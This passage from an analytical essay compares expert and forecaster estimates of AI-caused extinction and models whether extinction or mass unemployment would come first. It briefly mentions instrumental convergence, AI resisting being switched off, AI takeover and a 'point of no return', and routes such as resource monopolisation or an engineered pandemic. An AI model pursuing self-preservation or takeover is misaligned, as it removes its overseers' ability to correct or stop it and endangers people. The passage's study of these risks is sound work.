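The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. One commenter on the results suggested that the group had to rely on such arguments because anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point out that nobody has ever built a superintelligence or a technology that could kill everyone. Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign.

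This assumes that humanity survives unless something unusual happens. The concerned group began the summary of its position with the claim that "non-extinction requires many things to go right". On that view, the sceptics need the long argument. Carlsmith and Soares had the same dispute about whether to list the conditions for catastrophe or for survival. A rule about the burden of proof can't resolve the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what would happen if nobody did anything special.

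Some of the disagreement may come from differences unrelated to AI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics. Karger suspects that the two sides disagree more generally about how fragile the world is, and would like to ask both how close the Cold War came to nuclear disaster. Personality could also matter. The sceptics in the 2023 study were more likely to meet deadlines, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences, but the study didn't measure either trait.

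### How much experts know about AI safety

Severin Field looked at another possible cause in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with ideas from AI safety and their reactions to arguments for taking the field seriously. Their answers split them into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control.

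Of the experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

This might be because learning about AI safety makes people more worried. If so, some sceptics would change their minds if they read more, and the estimates of people who know the subject should count for more. But people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it. If that explains the link, familiarity is a result of concern and isn't evidence that the concern is justified. The choice of concepts could also exaggerate the link, since a sceptic might have thought about machines that resist being switched off without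 knowing the term worried people use for the idea.

A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations, and the other evidence is mixed. At the Harvard event, newcomers often raised their estimates after an hour and none lowered them. This fits the idea that learning causes concern, but they had mainly heard the case for one side. The sceptics in the 2023 study spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their estimates. In AI Impacts' survey, researchers who had thought little about the effects of very intelligent machines gave the same 5% median as the whole sample. Information seems to affect people most when they don't yet have a settled opinion. A better test would randomly assign some experts to read about AI safety and others to read something else, then compare their estimates a few months later.

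### Which causes matter most

The table ranks the causes by how many percentage points separate two typical answers. One cause is the choice between reporting the mean and the median, which changes a survey's headline figure even though the responses are the same.

| Cause | Comparison | Gap in percentage points | Higher figure divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Concerned group and sceptics, existential catastrophe by 2100 (20% and 0.12%) | 20 | About 170 |
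| Mean or median | AI researchers, extinction or similar disempowerment (16.2% and 5%) | 11 | 3 |
| Event | AI experts, AI catastrophe and AI extinction by 2100 (12% and 3%) | 9 | 4 |
| Answer format | The public, extinction from any cause by 2100 (5% and 1 in 15 million) | 5 | 750,000 |
| Assumptions | AI experts, extinction by 2100 with and without assuming AGI by 2070 (6% and 2%) | 4 | 3 |
| Deadline | AI experts, AI extinction by 2100 and by 2030 (3% and 0.02%) | 3 | 150 |

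The estimates that journalists usually quote mostly run from a few percent to nearly 100%, and they differ mainly because the people who made them hold different beliefs. Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance and Soares at least 77% for the same event by the same deadline. Both used percentages, so the answer format can't explain that gap, though it could have raised or lowered both figures.

The second most important reason these estimates differ is probably that they cover different events. Some people count disempowerment or deliberate misuse, while others count only extinction. For surveys, the choice between a mean and a median matters about as much, but it can't explain why two individuals disagree. Differences in deadlines and assumptions usually matter less, except when someone compares a forecast for the next few years with one for the whole century.

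The ranking is much less certain for estimates below 1%. The answer format has by far the largest ratio in the table, and nobody knows how strongly it affects experts. Two people who answer 0.1% and 0.00001% might have very different views of AI, or might both mean that extinction almost certainly won't happen.

The table also somewhat exaggerates the effect of beliefs, because the institute chose participants who disagreed. Two researchers picked at random would usually be closer together. The rows come from different groups of people, so the gaps can't be added up and treated as shares of a total.

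The 2023 study identified four important beliefs behind the gap: how soon AI will far surpass people at everything, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. It didn't measure how much of the gap each belief accounts for, so the evidence doesn't allow us to rank them. The tournament's experts and superforecasters have been about equally accurate so far, so we can't tell from their records which side to believe.

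Differences between groups may also reflect who takes part. The median estimate among AI safety leaders was five times the median among AI researchers, but the people who answered either survey may have been unusually worried to begin with. Without estimates from people before they entered the field, or from those who ignored the survey, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from expertise and how much from selection.

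## What the estimates imply about which comes first

No published survey or forecast seems to directly address whether extinction or mass unemployment would come first. Even Saeri and colleagues, who covered both unemployment and dangerous AI, asked about them separately. To infer the order, we have to combine estimates made for other purposes and add some assumptions.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a set of Metaculus questions about the world five years after AGI arrives. In October 2026, 168 forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct by that point. The median forecast on employment, from only 28 forecasters, was that 39.7% of Americans would have jobs, compared with about 59% in November 2026. If everyone who lost a job still wanted one, about 36% of the people who wanted work would be without it, which is well above severe unemployment but short of mass unemployment.

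Employment would have to fall below about 31% of adults before most people who wanted work could not find it. The lower quartile of the Metaculus forecast was 17.7%, so the forecasters gave a fall below 31% between a 25% and a 50% chance. Both forecasts had been slightly gloomier in 2025. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the U.S.’s employment to population* (2024) had a median of 37.5% that July, and will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) stood at 2% in October.

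On these figures, mass unemployment within five years of AGI is at least 25 times as likely as extinction. The figures are rough, because different people answered the two questions and some may have imagined Americans choosing not to work. They also don't show which would come first if humans did die out. A forecaster could give extinction a 1% chance and still think that, if it happened, it would happen in the first year, before many people had lost their jobs.

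### What follows without extra assumptions

Extinction can come first only if it happens. Within any given period, therefore,

P(extinction first) ≤ P(extinction)

Axios reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. If we take the figure as 10%, the chance that extinction happens within that decade and before mass unemployment is at most 10%. If we instead use the 2022 superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100, the chance that extinction comes first this century is at most 0.38%.

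There is also a minimum. If extinction happens during the period and mass unemployment does not, extinction came first, so

P(extinction first) ≥ P(extinction) − P(mass unemployment)

Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance and mass unemployment a 4% chance over the same ten years must put the chance that extinction comes first between 6% and 10%. The 6% minimum is the extinction estimate minus the unemployment estimate. Most forecasters consider mass unemployment more likely than extinction, so their minimum is zero.

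### Constant yearly risks

The simplest way to get a single figure is to assume that each event is equally likely to happen in every year, and that neither affects the other. Let *a* be the yearly rate for extinction and *b* the yearly rate for mass unemployment. The chance that extinction comes first within *T* years is then

*a*/(*a* + *b*) × (1 − e^(−(*a*+*b*)*T*))

The bracketed expression on the right is the chance that at least one of the events happens within the period. The fraction is the share of those cases in which extinction happens first.

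A 10% chance of extinction over ten years gives *a* = −ln(0.9)/10, or about 0.0105. For mass unemployment, suppose purely as an illustration that there is a 50% chance of it by 2050. Over the 24 years from the end of 2026, that gives *b* = ln(2)/24, or about 0.029. The chance that extinction comes first within ten years is

0.267 × 0.326 ≈ 8.7%

The chance that mass unemployment comes first in the same decade is about 24%, and the chance that neither happens is about 67%.

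The result of 8.7% is close to the maximum of 10% because mass unemployment has only about a 25% chance of arriving within the decade. That 25% may be too high, since forecasters on Metaculus expected the US long-term unemployment rate to be only 3.9% in 2035. But even if mass unemployment were impossible, the result would rise only to 10%, so the unemployment estimate hardly matters over a period this short.

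Spreading the superforecasters' 0.38% evenly over the 74 years to the end of 2100 gives an *a* of about 0.00005. With the same *b*, the chance that extinction comes first is about 0.04% within ten years and 0.16% by 2100. The chance that mass unemployment comes first by 2100 is about 88%.

Even 0.16% is probably too high for the superforecasters, because they expected nearly all of the danger to come after 2030, and a later extinction leaves more time for mass unemployment to happen first. Assuming a constant rate is also a problem for the higher estimate, since a 10% risk per decade adds up to a 65% chance of extinction over a century, which Hubinger never predicted.

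### Why the two events are not independent

A worse problem is that the two events aren't independent, because both depend on how capable AI becomes. LEAP's experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2050 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated the share of this century's global catastrophe risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Economists surveyed for the institute's study of the economy expected fewer people in the labour force if AI advanced rapidly. Grace considers extinction and unemployment basically the same issue.

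Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives within ten years, and that neither extinction nor mass unemployment can happen without it. If it arrives, suppose extinction has a 20% chance of happening within those ten years and mass unemployment a 50% chance. The overall chances are then 10% and 25%, almost exactly the same as in the constant-rate example.

If extinction and mass unemployment were independent, both would be on course to happen within the decade in 2.5% of futures (10% × 25%). With AGI as their common cause, the figure is 5% (50% × 20% × 50%). If extinction comes first in half of the futures where both are on course to happen, it comes first in 7.5% of all futures with AGI as the common cause, compared with 8.75% under independence.

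There is also no good reason to expect the races to be even. Extinction would come first in 5% of futures if employers always replaced workers faster than AI could kill everyone, and in 10% if AI were always faster. The order depends on the lags that Kokotajlo described, which a model with two unrelated yearly rates cannot include.

### Separating the risk from the order

We can avoid assuming independence by splitting the question in two:

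P(extinction first) = P(extinction) × P(it came first, if it happened)

This equation is true no matter how the two events are connected. We can call the last term the "conditional chance". If the chance of extinction is 10% and the conditional chance is 60%, the chance that extinction comes first is 6%.

The table repeats the calculation for several published estimates. The percentages at the top of the last four columns are possible values of the conditional chance, not anyone's forecasts. The estimates cover different events and deadlines. If an estimate includes disempowerment, the result is the chance that either extinction or disempowerment comes first.

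| Whose estimate | Event | Estimate | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.04% | 0.11% | 0.23% | 0.34% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within a decade | 10% | 1% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
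| AI researchers, 2023 (mean) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 16.2% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 9.7% | 14.6% |
| Soares, 2021 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | 77% | 7.7% | 23% | 46% | 69% |

People who disagree about whether AI will be misaligned, or whether it could kill everyone, are mostly arguing about which row is right, and those who disagree about how quickly employers will adopt AI, or whether a takeover needs robots, about which column. Some questions affect both. Slow progress in robotics, for example, would make extinction less likely and also change what happened to jobs before it.

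Two people can give the same chance that extinction comes before mass unemployment, even if they disagree about how likely extinction is and how likely it would be to come first if it happened. One might give extinction a 2% chance and be 90% sure that, if it happened, it would come first. Another might give it a 30% chance but expect most people to lose their jobs beforehand, leaving only a 6% chance that extinction, if it happened, would come first. Both would put the overall chance that extinction happens and comes first at 1.8%.

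Very few estimates in the table support the claim that extinction will *probably* come before mass unemployment. Starting from his estimate of 77%, Soares would need to think there is at least a 65% chance that extinction, if it happens, comes first. Kestin and Soares recorded a mean estimate of 50.5% from their Harvard audience before the event. Someone with that estimate would have to be 99% sure that extinction, if it happens, comes first.

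Someone can also be almost certain of doom and still expect mass unemployment first. Roman Yampolskiy has put his p(doom) at 99.99%, and Fortune (2025) reported his view that unemployment could reach 99% within five years. If he expects that to happen while people are still alive, he may see little chance that extinction, if it comes, will come first.

### What the conditional chance might be

The blogger Scott Alexander comes closest to estimating the conditional chance in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, because he measures both delays from the arrival of AGI. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that it will actually be doing half of them within three years of its arrival, and a 50% chance within ten. He gives the same chances of reaching the point of no return within three and ten years.

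This suggests roughly even odds, though those figures would be much the same if one event usually came slightly before the other. In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI has automated more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s. The point of no return comes around the same time or a little later, so job losses come slightly first.

Alexander estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point would want to eliminate humanity. If such AIs arrive and would succeed, and the conditional chance is 50%, the probability that extinction comes first is 10%. Alexander didn't do this calculation, and his timing estimates assume no nuclear war and no international pause on AI research.

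His definitions may understate the conditional chance. Half of knowledge work is much less than half of all work, so mass unemployment would probably come later than the milestone he uses. His point of no return also requires an AI to have a plan for running its power supply and data centres after humans are gone, but people could lose control for good before then.

The conditional chance is lower if we date extinction by the last death. Metaculus has also asked when the last human would die if AI caused extinction before 2300, and the median answer in October 2025 was February 2046. That is about 15 years after November 2030, the site's median date in October 2026 for the first general AI system. Alexander's median for AI taking over half of knowledge work is only ten years. Anyone who accepted all these dates would expect a good deal of job loss before extinction.

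However, the forecasters gave a 25% chance that the last death in such a future would come before May 2033, which would leave employers very little time to replace most workers. The conditional chance therefore depends on the deadline. A value of 60% is easier to defend for an extinction within ten years than for one at any time this century, so it fits Hubinger's estimate better than the superforecasters'.

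Which comes first also depends on how AI would kill people. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* describes a market on the prediction site Manifold about how AI would kill everyone, if it did. Traders thought a slow monopolisation of resources was most likely, followed by an engineered pandemic. Slow monopolisation would probably put most people out of work before it killed them, while a pandemic could kill people who still had jobs. But the traders use play money, and nobody could collect winnings if AI did kill everyone, so the market is really a poll, as a commenter on Kendiukhov's post points out.

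Karnofsky still makes the best argument for a high conditional chance. He argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI would have to be extraordinarily versatile to leave people unemployable. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, likewise thinks models would have to be considerably better to cause mass unemployment than to be used for phishing or mass surveillance. But both are arguing about what AI must be able to do, and neither gives a percentage.

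### Severe unemployment and the point of no return

Extinction is less likely to come before severe unemployment than before mass unemployment, since severe unemployment would normally arrive earlier.

In December 2025, traders gave an 18% chance that AI would push US unemployment above 10% before 2030, in a market listed as related on Manifold's *When will the US unemployment rate (U3 or U6) increase*. Over four years, that is equivalent to a yearly rate of about 0.05. If we use this rate for *b* in the constant-rate formula and assume a 10% chance of extinction per decade, the chance that extinction happens within ten years and before mass unemployment falls from 8.7% to 7.9%.

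The real difference is probably larger, because an AI able to kill everyone within ten years would probably have put many people out of work already, and the constant-rate formula doesn't account for this. The market is also a weak source. Traders gave only a 20% chance that AI would raise unemployment by three percentage points before 2030. They gave almost the same chance, 18%, to unemployment rising above 10%, which would take about twice as large an increase. Neither market required unemployment to stay high.

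Dating extinction from the point of no return makes it more likely to come first, because the date is earlier and because more of the possible extinctions count as happening before any given deadline. Suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone is dead within ten years, and a further 4% chance that the point of no return has passed by then but the deaths come later. The calculation then uses 14% as the chance of extinction, and the maximum also rises to 14%.

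The next table combines both changes. The conditional chances are assumptions, chosen to show the direction of each effect.

| Chance that extinction comes first within ten years | Dated from the last death | Dated from the point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with mass unemployment | 10% × 60% = 6% | 14% × 75% = 10.5% |
| Compared with severe unemployment | 10% × 30% = 3% | 14% × 50% = 7% |

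The answers range from 3% to 10.5% although every cell describes the same beliefs about AI.

Including other existential catastrophes would raise the figures again. Alexander thinks that if the first AIs past the point of no return don't eliminate humanity, there is still a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential. That adds 24 percentage points (80% × 30%) to his 20%, making 44%. But some of those 24 points come from human dictators, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. A dictator might need AI that could replace soldiers and officials, while a nuclear war could start before AI had replaced many workers, so the chance of coming before mass unemployment, if the catastrophe happens, would not be the same for both.
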